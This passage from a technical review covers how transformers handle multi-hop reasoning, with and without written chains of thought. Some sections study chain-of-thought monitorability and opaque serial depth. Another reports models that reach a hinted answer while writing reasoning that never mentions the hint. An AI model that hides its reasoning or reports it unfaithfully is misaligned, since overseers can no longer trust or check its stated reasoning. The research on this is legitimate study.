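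The unusual combinations make memorised answers less likely, and 60% is far too high for a model that could never combine facts learned separately. But the score doesn't show why Gemini failed on the rest. If the explanation for small models also applies to Gemini, it should fail mostly on questions whose second fact was rarely combined with others in its training text. That could also be why the models tested on SOCRATES did so much better when the bridge was a country than when it was a year. Checking this would require the training data, which, as Karmim and colleagues point out, companies don't disclose.

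## How many steps can a model take before it writes anything down?

Better training can fix many two-hop failures, and so can sharing weights between layers, but neither adds layers to the model. If each lookup needed its own layer, a 60-layer model could chain at most 60 lookups before it had to write something down.

The limit is hard to determine because it depends on the kind of chain. A network can cover eight steps of some chains in three rounds, while other chains seem to need at least one layer per step. The limit also changes if the model gets extra tokens to work on or if its layers run more than once.

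### What a fixed number of layers rules out

A ball is hidden under one of five cups, and each move in a series rotates the positions of three cups. A person can find the ball by following it from move to move. A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't solve this puzzle for arbitrarily long series, whatever its weights.

The argument compares transformers with circuits made of simple gates. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and checks whether at least (or at most) a certain number of them are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve when their depth, the length of the longest path from input to output, is the same for every input length. The number of gates can grow with the length of the input, up to some power of that length. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers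 can only solve problems in this class. A longer list of moves gives the model more positions to process in parallel, but no extra layers.

The cup puzzle is at least as hard as every problem in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and that most complexity theorists believe is larger. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) use rearrangements of five items as an example and point out that, if NC¹ is larger, a transformer needs more layers as the number of moves grows. Nobody has proved that NC¹ is larger, which is why the claim above includes "probably".

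Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the number of bits in each of the model's values grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. This seems reasonable because real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16, and *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone would use.

The theorem's other conditions matter more in practice. It covers only exact solutions on arbitrarily long inputs, so we can't use it to determine whether a 60-layer model can follow the ball through 20 moves. It also doesn't apply to a model that reads back its own output.

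### Eight hops in three rounds

Suppose a prompt lists who passes a parcel to whom, and asks who has Ann's parcel after eight passes. Each person's entry has its own position in the prompt, so a transformer can update all the entries at once. In each round, it looks up the person named in each entry and replaces that name with the one in that person's entry.

| Entry | In the prompt | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
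|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ben | Cal | Eve | **Ida** |
| Ben | Cal | Dee | Fay | – |
| Cal | Dee | Eve | Gus | – |
| Dee | Eve | Fay | Hal | – |
| Eve | Fay | Gus | Ida | – |
| Fay | Gus | Hal | – | – |
| Gus | Hal | Ida | – | – |
| Hal | Ida | – | – | – |

After one round, every name is two passes ahead, then four, then eight. If $f_r(x)$ is the name in entry $x$ after round $r$, the rule is

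$$f_{r+1}(x) = f_r(f_r(x))$$

This trick, called pointer doubling, gets the answer in three rounds instead of eight, but it does a lot of work on entries that turn out not to matter. It also works for the cups, because a network can merge the moves in pairs, halving the list each time.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that a transformer can do this on a similar task. To make one hop from the last letter of a string, the model finds the previous occurrence of that letter and takes the letter that followed it. In "baebcabebdea", the first hop from the final "a" gives "b", and a second hop gives "c". For $k$ hops, their construction needs

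$$\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers, so one hop takes two layers and eight hops take five. By this formula, 60 layers would be enough for more than $10^{17}$ hops.

The construction uses only one attention head per layer and vectors whose size doesn't grow with the prompt. However, it assumes that the calculation at each position can be any function, which overstates what MLP blocks can compute. The order of the prompt also matters because attention requires each hop to go back to an earlier point in the text, as it does in this task. For the parcel example to work the same way, the prompt would have to list the passes from last to first.

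Sanford and colleagues also argue that models of modest width can't do much better than this when the number of hops grows with the length of the prompt. Their argument depends on an unproven conjecture in parallel computing that machines with limited memory need a logarithmic number of rounds to tell one large loop from two loops half the size.

Transformers can learn this construction through training. The researchers trained small transformers on strings of 100 tokens with up to 16 hops. A four-layer model did well up to 4 hops, a five-layer model up to 8, and a six-layer model on all 16. The attention patterns closely matched the intermediate pointers in the construction. These models were trained only on this task, so we can't assume that a general language model learns to do the same.

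### A chain that resists doubling

Suppose each person in the parcel game has several possible recipients, and a list of codes at the end of the prompt determines which one applies at each pass. The model can no longer copy a name from Ben's entry into Ann's, because Ben's next recipient depends on a code that comes later in the text, and the model can't use later text when it processes Ann's entry. It would have to store a separate result there for every possible code.

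Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, study a task of this kind called sequential function composition. The prompt gives a series of functions, with the last one to apply coming first, followed by the arguments $w$. The model starts with $i_1$ and computes

$$i_2 = f_2(w_1, i_1), \quad i_3 = f_3(w_2, i_2), \quad \ldots, \quad i_L = f_L(w_{L-1}, i_{L-1})$$

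*Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024) proved that an ordinary language model with $L$ layers can't apply $L$ functions in sequence, each to the previous one's output, on long prompts unless its width grows as a power of the prompt's length. A very small model can do it if it has one more layer. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture. Earlier work, such as *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), had established such limits only for a single layer.

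The difficulty arises because positions can't see later text. In an encoder, a transformer where every position can read every other, the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of $L$.

The theorem is less useful for predicting what a particular model can do. It applies when

$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads per layer, $d$ is the dimension of each head, $p$ is the number of bits per value and $n$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. A model as wide as GPT-2 small has 12 heads of dimension 64, so with 16-bit values the left side is 12,288. For a two-layer model of this width, the condition only holds if the prompt has more than $10^{1000}$ tokens. The result shows that depth can matter a great deal in principle, but it places no limit on any real model with a real prompt.

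### When the facts are in the weights

Most of the questions in earlier sections are about facts the model learned in training, and doubling is much harder to use on them. In "the boss of the teacher of the mentor of Ann", for example, no position holds an entry for Ben, Ann's mentor, so the model can't start looking up Ben's teacher until it has worked out that Ben is the mentor.

The model could try combining the relations first, working out "the boss of the teacher of" as a single operation before it knows which person to start from. This is easy with cups, because any series of moves produces one of only 60 rearrangements. But for a million people, the combined operation is a table with a million rows. Storing it takes about 20 million bits, far more than the 128,000 bits in an activation with 8,000 values of 16 bits each.

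A model could also store combined relations in its weights, much as people learn "grandmother" as a relation of its own. But 20 relations make 400 pairs and 160,000 chains of four. So for facts in the weights, doubling looks practical only when there are few entities or the relations follow simple rules.

Yao and colleagues try to prove that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops. Their bound is

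$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

for $k$ hops, with $d$ now the width of the whole activation. It holds for some sets of relations but not all, and assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on which person the question is about. The authors consider this reasonable but can't prove that it's harmless. More importantly, the bound is extremely loose. For GPT-2 small with 16-bit values, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the theorem doesn't demand even a second layer until the chain has over a million hops.

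The experiments tell us more. Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", along with multi-hop questions about them, and tested the models on new questions. These are the accuracies for shallow models on the smaller of two datasets, where guessing scores about 2%:

| Question | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
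| 2 hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

At a 90% accuracy threshold, the models need three, four and five layers, or one more for each added hop. But the paper elsewhere counts 80% as success, and at that threshold they need three, four and four, which fits a logarithmic rule just as well. Three chain lengths are too few to tell whether the number of layers needed grows linearly or logarithmically.

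The activations give better evidence that the model goes one hop at a time. In a 12-layer model trained on four-hop questions, probes could consistently find all the bridge entities only at the last token. The researchers then patched in activations from questions that differed in a single bridge entity. Changing the first entity had the most effect in layer 1, changing the second in layers 2 and 3, and changing the later ones in higher layers.

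### The price of each extra hop

The same study measured how many training questions a model needs. In the larger dataset, there are 500 people and 20 relations, and all the questions start from the same 100 people. The table shows the smallest training set tested that brought accuracy above 80%:

| Hops | Possible questions | Questions in training | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
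| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Three hops needed 10 times as many questions as two, and four hops needed 100 times as many. With half the data, accuracy on three-hop and four-hop questions was only 5–6%. On the smaller dataset, which has 10 relations, the number of questions needed rose more slowly, to 5 times as many for three hops and 20 times as many for four.

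These multiples are relative to a two-hop training set, and the researchers didn't look for the smallest such set that would work. If models can learn two hops from fewer questions, the true growth is steeper. On the other hand, all the runs stopped after 20,000 or 40,000 training steps. Wang and colleagues' models learned to combine facts only long after they had memorised their training data, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more training.

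The number of possible chains seems to matter more than their length. When the researchers allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000. Bigger models didn't reduce the data needed on the smaller dataset, where GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large required the same multiples of the original training data as the small model.

Training on easier questions first greatly reduced the amount of data needed. A model that started with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Counting the easier questions, it needed about 232,000 in total. Mixing the same easier questions with the four-hop ones from the start gave only modest gains.

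Ordinary pretraining has no such curriculum, and four-hop chains of facts must be rare in natural text. This could partly explain why large models get worse so quickly as chains get longer, although an experiment with 20 relations can't show how much of the decline comes from this.

### Thinking over dots

A model can also do better without extra layers or extra facts if the prompt gives it some meaningless text to process before it answers. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put filler such as a row of dots or "1 2 3 4 5" between the question and the answer. They tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2:

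| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 35% |
| Last letter of a place's capital, and similar two-hop questions | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations given in the prompt | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler gives the model extra positions that can attend to the question and hold intermediate results, but it doesn't let the model take more steps in a row. The dots go through the layers in parallel with the other tokens, and each path from the question to the answer still goes up through the layers only once. Filler placed before the question gave no benefit, as expected, because those positions can't attend to the question.

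The logit lens showed some of this work. On the addition task, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared, but the sum did not.

The answer also depended on the information stored at the dots. The researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They patched one question's run by replacing its attention keys and values at the dots with those from the other's run. Later positions can read only these keys and values from the dots. The other question's answer rose from about 96th place in the model's ranking to 11th, but it became the model's answer only 13% of the time, so the dots probably weren't the only source of information. On the task with two recalled numbers, patching only the 12 positions where the first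 number was readable produced 93% of the effect of patching all the filler.

It's surprising that the equations benefited the most, because they form a chain in which each value depends on the one before. In DeepSeek, the same intermediate values appeared in the same order of depth as without filler, but spread across the dots. So the model seems to do its usual calculation rather than a longer one, but with more space and perhaps less interference between the values. Brauer and colleagues acknowledge that they made this comparison visually and on a single task.

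Filler doesn't help every model. Qwen 3 480B, a model of similar scale, improved slightly on the letter questions and not at all on addition. Researchers who tried filler on commercial models in 2023 found no gain, so the ability to use it may have come with scale or newer training.

Filler also helps on longer chains of facts. In the LessWrong tests, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions correctly. On three-hop questions, according to Brauer and colleagues, it got 18% right without filler and 34% after counting to 300. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better. Still, a deep network could in theory handle far more than three hops, so the 18% score suggests that depth isn't the main thing limiting these models on short chains.

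When a model outputs only a row of dots and an answer, the intermediate values can often be recovered from its activations. One procedure ranked the words found by the logit lens, then asked another language model to interpret the list. It recovered the intermediate values 82–94% of the time. The tasks were easy to decode, though, because every intermediate value was a number or a name. The second model also relied on contextual clues in the list. Without them, its success rate on DeepSeek's two-number additions fell from 82% to 36%.

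### Running the same layers again

The direct way to get more steps is to send the activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. Geiping and colleagues built such a model in 2025 and called the approach recurrent depth, while others call such models looped transformers. A 60-layer block run four times allows as many sequential steps as a 240-layer network, with a quarter of the weights, and the number of loops can vary from one question to the next. Unlike a chain of thought, the extra loops produce no text to read.

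*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much reasoning an architecture could do without showing it. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through anything a person could interpret, such as a written token. Each step on that path is a basic operation on one or two numbers. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs and then add the two results. Adding 4,096 numbers this way takes 12 steps.

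In principle, the measure uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network, so arranging the calculation inefficiently doesn't increase it. Finding that circuit is usually impossible, so in practice researchers calculate an upper bound from a circuit they know. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound ranges from 4,490 for the smallest they analysed to 11,662 for the largest.

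Most of Gemma's 11,662 steps are additions inside matrix multiplications, and a single lookup needs many of them, so Gemma can take far fewer than 11,662 steps of reasoning. The measure is still useful for comparing architectures. In the largest Gemma model, the length of the text accounts for only 340 of the steps, even when the text is as long as the model allows. A model that feeds its final activation back in as the next input, instead of a written token, multiplies its depth by the number of times it does so. A thousand of these "latent thoughts" in a Gemma-sized model would raise the bound to over 11 million. If a model can save activations to a permanent memory and build on them later, the number of steps has no fixed limit.

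The result depends on what counts as interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, suggest a rule that developers can apply before training. Roughly, a token counts if the model first learned it by imitating human text or other human-readable material, and if nobody has since changed the model to use it as a code for something else. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, they estimate the depth as

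$$L \cdot (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

With 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 9,000. Doubling the width adds only 400, while running the layers twice gives 18,000. No open model with a written chain of thought exceeds 17,000. (These figures aren't directly comparable with the Gemma ones above, because the two papers allow different basic operations.)

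The measure can be too high or too low. Sheffield and colleagues say it overstates the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which does some long but trivial calculations in sequence. Their rule also treats a chain of thought as readable even if training has turned it into gibberish, and it barely accounts for filler tokens, although these nearly doubled Gemini's accuracy on three-hop questions.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

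Looping became a more pressing question in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its system card shows that the model's chain of thought is substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier OpenAI models. Some reports suggested that Astra might be a looped transformer.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This rules out extreme designs, such as a model that runs through thousands of latent thoughts before it writes a word. Astra could still use loops, because a model that runs 60 layers twice has about the same depth as an ordinary 120-layer model.

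A factor of two could also be a big change. Open models have hardly become deeper since GPT-4, though Kimi K3 is a recent exception. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep. They consider it plausible that greater depth contributed significantly to the drop in monitorability, but say the cause is unclear. Training changes can also make a chain of thought harder to follow without adding depth.

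The statement is hard to check because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their designs secret should report a model's depth as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is public, calculating both the same way.

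## What changes when the model writes its steps out?

Suppose a model responds to the spider prompt by first writing "The animal that spins webs is a spider. A spider has". The word "spider" is now part of the text, so it enters the network at the first layer, and the model needs only a one-step lookup to recall how many legs a spider has.

Writing the steps out avoids both problems that can make two-hop questions fail. The bridge entity can't arrive too late, and the upper layers don't need their own copy of the spider's leg count, because the lower layers can do the lookup. This is probably much of why GPT-4o did so much better on SOCRATES when it wrote out its steps.

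However, each written token carries little information, at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. If "spider" and "caterpillar" both scored highly, the text records only the one that was chosen. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as processing with no limit on the number of sequential steps, but with a severe bottleneck at every token.

### How much power does writing add?

The cup puzzle becomes easy when the model writes down which cup hides the ball after each move. The next position depends only on the current position and the next move, so each forward pass needs only one small computation, however long the series is.

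Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved a general version of this. For an input of length $n$ and $t(n)$ written tokens, they showed that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

The left half means that if a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, can solve a problem in $t(n)$ steps, some transformer can solve it by writing about $t(n)$ tokens. The right half means that a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in roughly the square of that time, ignoring logarithmic factors. The time is squared because each new token attends to all the earlier ones.

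How much this helps depends on how the number of tokens grows with the input:

| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ (20 for a million-token input) | At most the problems a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| About $n$ | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cup puzzle |
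| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem where a logarithmic number of tokens would help. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such results, a transformer that can write an unlimited number of tokens can simulate any Turing machine.

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, and each written token stands for one of the machine's steps. The difficult part is finding what the machine last wrote at its current place on the tape. That place is the sum of all its moves so far, but attention computes averages, so a head gets the sum divided by the number of tokens. Place 3 looks like 0.3 after 10 tokens and 0.15 after 20. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by pairing each average with one divided by the number of tokens, and then rescaling.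 If $\phi(x, y)$ is the vector $(x, y, -x, -y)$ scaled to length one, then

$$\phi\!\left(\tfrac{3}{10}, \tfrac{1}{10}\right) = \phi\!\left(\tfrac{3}{20}, \tfrac{1}{20}\right) = \frac{(3, 1, -3, -1)}{\sqrt{20}}$$

Place 3 now has the same vector at every point in the text, so a later head can look for a match.

The construction needs an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual form of normalisation. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with $T$ written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve. In the paper's experiments, writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as composing permutations and repeated squaring, especially for shallow models.

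Is there a point beyond which more writing adds nothing? Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that there isn't, at least for budgets $r(n)$ that are no smaller than the input. For any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\mathsf{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathsf{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

Le and colleagues show that some problems with inputs of length $n$ can be solved with $n^{1.01}$ reasoning tokens but not with a number proportional to $n$. Merrill and Sabharwal's result already implied that raising a token budget to its ninth power lets a model solve more problems. To prove that smaller increases also help, Le and colleagues assume, for contradiction, that one of them never does. Adding meaningless symbols to the input makes it longer, so the same number of tokens becomes a smaller budget relative to the input's length. This lets them extend the assumption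 to the next larger budget, and the next, until it contradicts the ninth-power result. Like the other theorems, this one is about arbitrarily long inputs, so it can't be used to determine whether 200 tokens are better than 100 for a particular question.

Writing out the steps makes a task easier to learn. Pan and colleagues describe theoretical work in which written steps reduce the training data needed for a whole task to the amount needed for its hardest single step. Models answering multi-hop questions without written steps, by contrast, needed far more training data with each added hop. Writing also adds depth, but that is probably not its main benefit for short chains, since large models have dozens of layers and still get many three-hop questions wrong.

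Pan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 benchmarks in which prompting models to write out their steps helped a lot on mathematics and symbolic logic, helped much less on other tasks, and sometimes made results worse.

### How the network uses its own text

*Iteration Head* (2024) describes a two-layer transformer that works through a list one item at a time. To decide whether the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 contain an odd number of 1s, the model tracks whether the count so far is odd or even. For each bit, it writes 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even, so it should write 1, 1, 0, 1.

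The bits are at positions 1 to 4, and a marker at position 5 ends the input. At position 7, the current token is the second written result, which is 1. The first layer works out which bit comes next:

$$t = 7 - 5 + 1 = 3$$

An attention head in the second layer, the iteration head, uses this number to fetch the third bit, which is also 1. The previous result is the current token, so it is already in the residual stream and no head has to fetch it. The second MLP block combines the two 1s and produces 0, the correct third result. The same two layers can do this for a list of any length, as long as they can still distinguish the positions.

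In ordinary text, the last result may be many words back, so a head would have to fetch that too. Pan and colleagues use the term in this broader sense, for heads that carry earlier written results forward, such as one that reads "Step 4" to produce "Step 5".

Studies of larger models also provide evidence. In Llama 2, Dutta and colleagues (2024) found attention heads in the early layers that move information between related terms in the prompt, picking out the relations that matter for the current step. Rai and Yao (2024) found neurons in the same family of models that hold partial results, such as a carried digit in a sum. In tasks that require tracking a changing state, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found neurons in the later MLP blocks that correspond to particular states and update with each written step.

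These findings suggest that, roughly, early attention collects the information needed for a step and later MLP blocks update the result. But the findings come from different tasks and models, so no one has shown that a single model does all of this when it solves a problem.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the extra computation matters more than the meaning of the words, since models can benefit from writing only dots. But dots don't let a model take more steps in a row, so they can't explain how it gets through a longer chain of reasoning.

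### Removing the silent intermediates

If a model's written steps hold its intermediate results, the model should depend less on holding them internally. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They removed the ten most active J-lens directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations at every token position across a band of layers. With these directions removed, the model attempted the problems either by answering directly or by writing out its steps.

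The model withstood the ablation substantially better when it wrote out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in J-space. This fits their two-hop results, where the strongest version of the same ablation reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

The ablation's design explains part of the difference, because it spared the model's ten most likely next words. Suppose a problem requires the intermediate result 42. A model that answers directly never outputs "42", so the ablation can remove it. But when a model writes its steps out, "42" is among its most likely next words as it finishes that step, so the ablation spares the number just when it is needed.

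This makes it harder to tell how well the model would perform if the ablation were equally severe in both cases. The finding is still meaningful, because writing turns an unwritten intermediate result into an output. The written solutions also give the model many more tokens to work with. Comparing them with direct answers given after the same amount of filler would show how much the extra tokens matter.

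### Answers that come before the text is finished

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of its written reasoning a model needs. The study used the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. The models attempted 250 school mathematics problems in each of 11 languages, reasoning in the language of the question.

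The researchers cut off each piece of reasoning after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its sentences and made the model answer immediately. With no reasoning, it was right about 20% of the time in languages such as English, French and Chinese. Accuracy rose steadily as the model was given more of the reasoning, and many of the early gains came before the correct answer appeared in it.

To summarise this, they calculated a latent reasoning score:

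$$\text{score} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,(1 - g(r))\,dr$$

Here $a(r)$ is the share of problems the model solves after seeing a fraction $r$ of the reasoning, and $g(r)$ is the share of those solved problems where the answer is already in the visible text. The score is therefore roughly the average share of problems the model solves before the answer appears in the text. From the smallest model to the largest, it rose from 0.38 to 0.53 in English and from 0.08 to 0.30 in Swahili.

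Liu, Zhao and colleagues go much too far in concluding that the written reasoning mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed. Suppose the written steps give 21, then 42, then 49, and the researchers cut them off after 42. If the model adds 7 and answers 49, this counts towards its latent reasoning score, even though two of the three steps were already written out. Only the cut at 0%, which leaves no written reasoning, tests whether the model can do without it, and at that cut the model failed on about 80% of the problems.

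Some of the remaining 20% could be memorised, because these problems have been public for years. The researchers took the questions that each model could solve without reasoning in at least one of ten attempts, and changed one number in each. In English, the largest model still gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts on 32% of the changed questions. About a tenth of the edits didn't change the answer, so the true rate of memorisation is probably below 32%. But the test counted only repeats of the old answer, so a model that gave a new wrong answer would also look as if it were reasoning.

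When the researchers reworded the questions and kept the numbers, the largest model solved 81% of the English ones without written reasoning, again with ten attempts, and 99% with it, so it wasn't just matching the original wording. But on the reworded Swahili questions, the smallest model's score fell from 45% to 35% when it wrote out its reasoning. Any mistake a model writes becomes part of the input for its later steps.

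### Changing a step that the model has written

Cutting text off removes everything after a certain point, so to test whether one step matters, researchers can change that step and let the model continue. In the spider example, they could change the text to "The animal that spins webs is an ant. An ant has". If the model continues with "6", it is using the written word "ant". They could also delete the sentence, have the model write many replacements, and see which ones change the final answer.

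Both results need careful interpretation. An answer of "6" shows that the model uses the written word, but not that it needed to write it, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 can work out that an animal that spins webs has eight legs without writing the intermediate step. An answer of "8" doesn't show that the original sentence was useless, because the question is still in the prompt and the model may have detected the error and worked out "spider" again.

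Models can recover from errors and gaps in their written steps. Pan and colleagues report that in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the neurons that tracked the state still worked when some written steps were noisy or missing. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found what they call silent error corrections. In these cases, a model makes a mistake in its written reasoning and later continues from the right value without mentioning the mistake, so the text at that point doesn't show the calculation that leads to the answer.

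### When does the text do the work?

Written steps are most likely to replace silent ones on hard problems. Liu, Zhao and colleagues also tested their models on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, where the largest model's latent reasoning score in English fell from 0.53 to 0.06. That figure alone is weak evidence, because the model solved few of these problems from partial reasoning at all. Nemotron 32B, which the researchers describe as trained with reinforcement learning, did much better, with an average accuracy of 43% across the cut-off points, but its latent reasoning score was still only 0.02. When it could answer from part of its reasoning, that part nearly always contained the answer already.

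On easier problems, a model can use both kinds of reasoning at once. Dutta and colleagues found that while Llama 2 was writing out its steps, it was also working toward an answer directly from the question, and the two routes merged in the later layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar on the Dallas prompt.

A model can also keep writing after it has found the answer. On the school problems, Nemotron often wrote the correct answer within about the first 20% of its sentences. The rest may have served as a check, but they can't have been needed to find the answer.

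It is harder to spot cases where something outside the reasoning determines the answer. In experiments described by Pan and colleagues, researchers put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, and models often wrote a derivation that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. In other experiments, reordering the options of a multiple-choice question changed the model's answer, and the written reasoning justified the new choice without mentioning the order.

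Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may still have led the model to its answer. The hint may have influenced the derivation one step at a time, in which case the text leaves out why the model took those steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a model should need written steps for tasks that take a lot of sequential computation. Copying a hint takes very little, so a model can do it without writing anything down, even in the middle of a problem it could solve only by writing out its steps.

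## Do different tasks run on the same parts of the network?

The experiments so far mostly studied one kind of question at a time, but a model handles every prompt with the same weights. It might have a separate mechanism for each task, in which case explaining how it adds numbers wouldn't help explain how it recalls capitals. Or it might reuse a smaller set of general-purpose parts across many tasks.

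Several studies found that the same attention heads perform the same function in different tasks. But Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between unrelated tasks, so overlap alone is weak evidence that two tasks share a method.

### Finding a name and finding a colour

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 384 attention heads. In indirect-object identification, the model completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In the coloured-objects task, the prompt lists objects, such as "a red cup, a green ball and a black pen", and asks what colour the ball is.

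The tasks don't look alike, but both require the model to pick one word from a short list and copy it. The researchers used path patching to find the heads that mattered, working backwards from the answer, and found similar steps in both:

| Step | Answering "Mary" | Answering "green" |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeat | Heads at the second "John" find the first one | Heads at "ball" in the question find "ball" in the list |
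| Send a signal to the end of the prompt | Inhibition heads mark "John" as a word to avoid | Content gatherer heads pass on which object the question is about |
| Copy a word | Mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its score | Mover heads attend to the colours and raise the score of whichever gets the most attention |

The name task also uses a "negative mover" head, which attends to the second "John" and lowers its score.

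To check the middle step of the colour task, the researchers stopped the content gatherer heads from attending to the question. Accuracy fell from about 50% to 35%, close to guessing among the three colours. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers made no difference.

In total, 32 heads ranked among the most important for at least one of the tasks, and 25 of them did so for both. The ratio, 78%, is the Jaccard index of the two circuits, the number of parts they share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them:

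$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two circuits of 20 components each share 14, they have 26 distinct components in total, so their index is 14/26, or about 0.54. This is a fairly strict measure, since each circuit contains 70% of the other's components. The 25 shared heads in GPT-2 Medium are also far more than the roughly two that random sets of heads of the same sizes would share.

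Merullo and colleagues tested two more tasks to see whether any pair would overlap this much. The first was to give a plausible end year for a war that began in, say, 1732. Only 4 of the 18 components in its circuit also belonged to the colour circuit, and 3 to the name circuit. The second was to name a country's capital. Four of the 16 components in its circuit, all of them mover heads, also belonged to both of the original circuits. So GPT-2 Medium seems to use some of the same heads to copy a name from a sentence and to extract "Paris" from its representation of France.

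The 78% figure counts only attention heads, because the researchers let the MLP blocks recompute freely. It also depends on their cutoff between important and unimportant heads, and they acknowledge that there is no settled rule for this. They picked the colour task because it seemed to need the same strategy as the name task, so we shouldn't expect other pairs of tasks to match this closely.

### Repairing one circuit with parts of another

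In the colour task, GPT-2 Medium always names one of the three listed colours, but it picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads that help rule out the wrong candidate in the name task are also active here, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one.

The researchers therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

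That number is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong and made the heads attend to them. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so directing it at the wrong colours was bound to help. Changing that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%.

The inhibition heads work mainly through the mover heads. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%. The mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer's lead, as the account of the name task predicts. So the inhibition heads and mover heads seem to work as a unit on very different inputs, even though GPT-2 Medium fails to use their connection properly on the colour task.

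Merullo and colleagues suspect that timing causes the failure. The content gatherer heads are in layers 11 and 12 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the inhibition heads may run before the model has fully determined which object the question is about. The same kind of problem would occur if a model identified a bridge entity too late to use it in the second lookup.

The overlap shrank in larger models. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer in each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of XL's top ten heads on the names task also behaved as mover heads on the colour task, and a fifth was a negative mover on both. A big model may have many heads that can do the same job and use different ones for different tasks. If so, counting shared heads would miss the similarity.

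### Counting in numbers and in months

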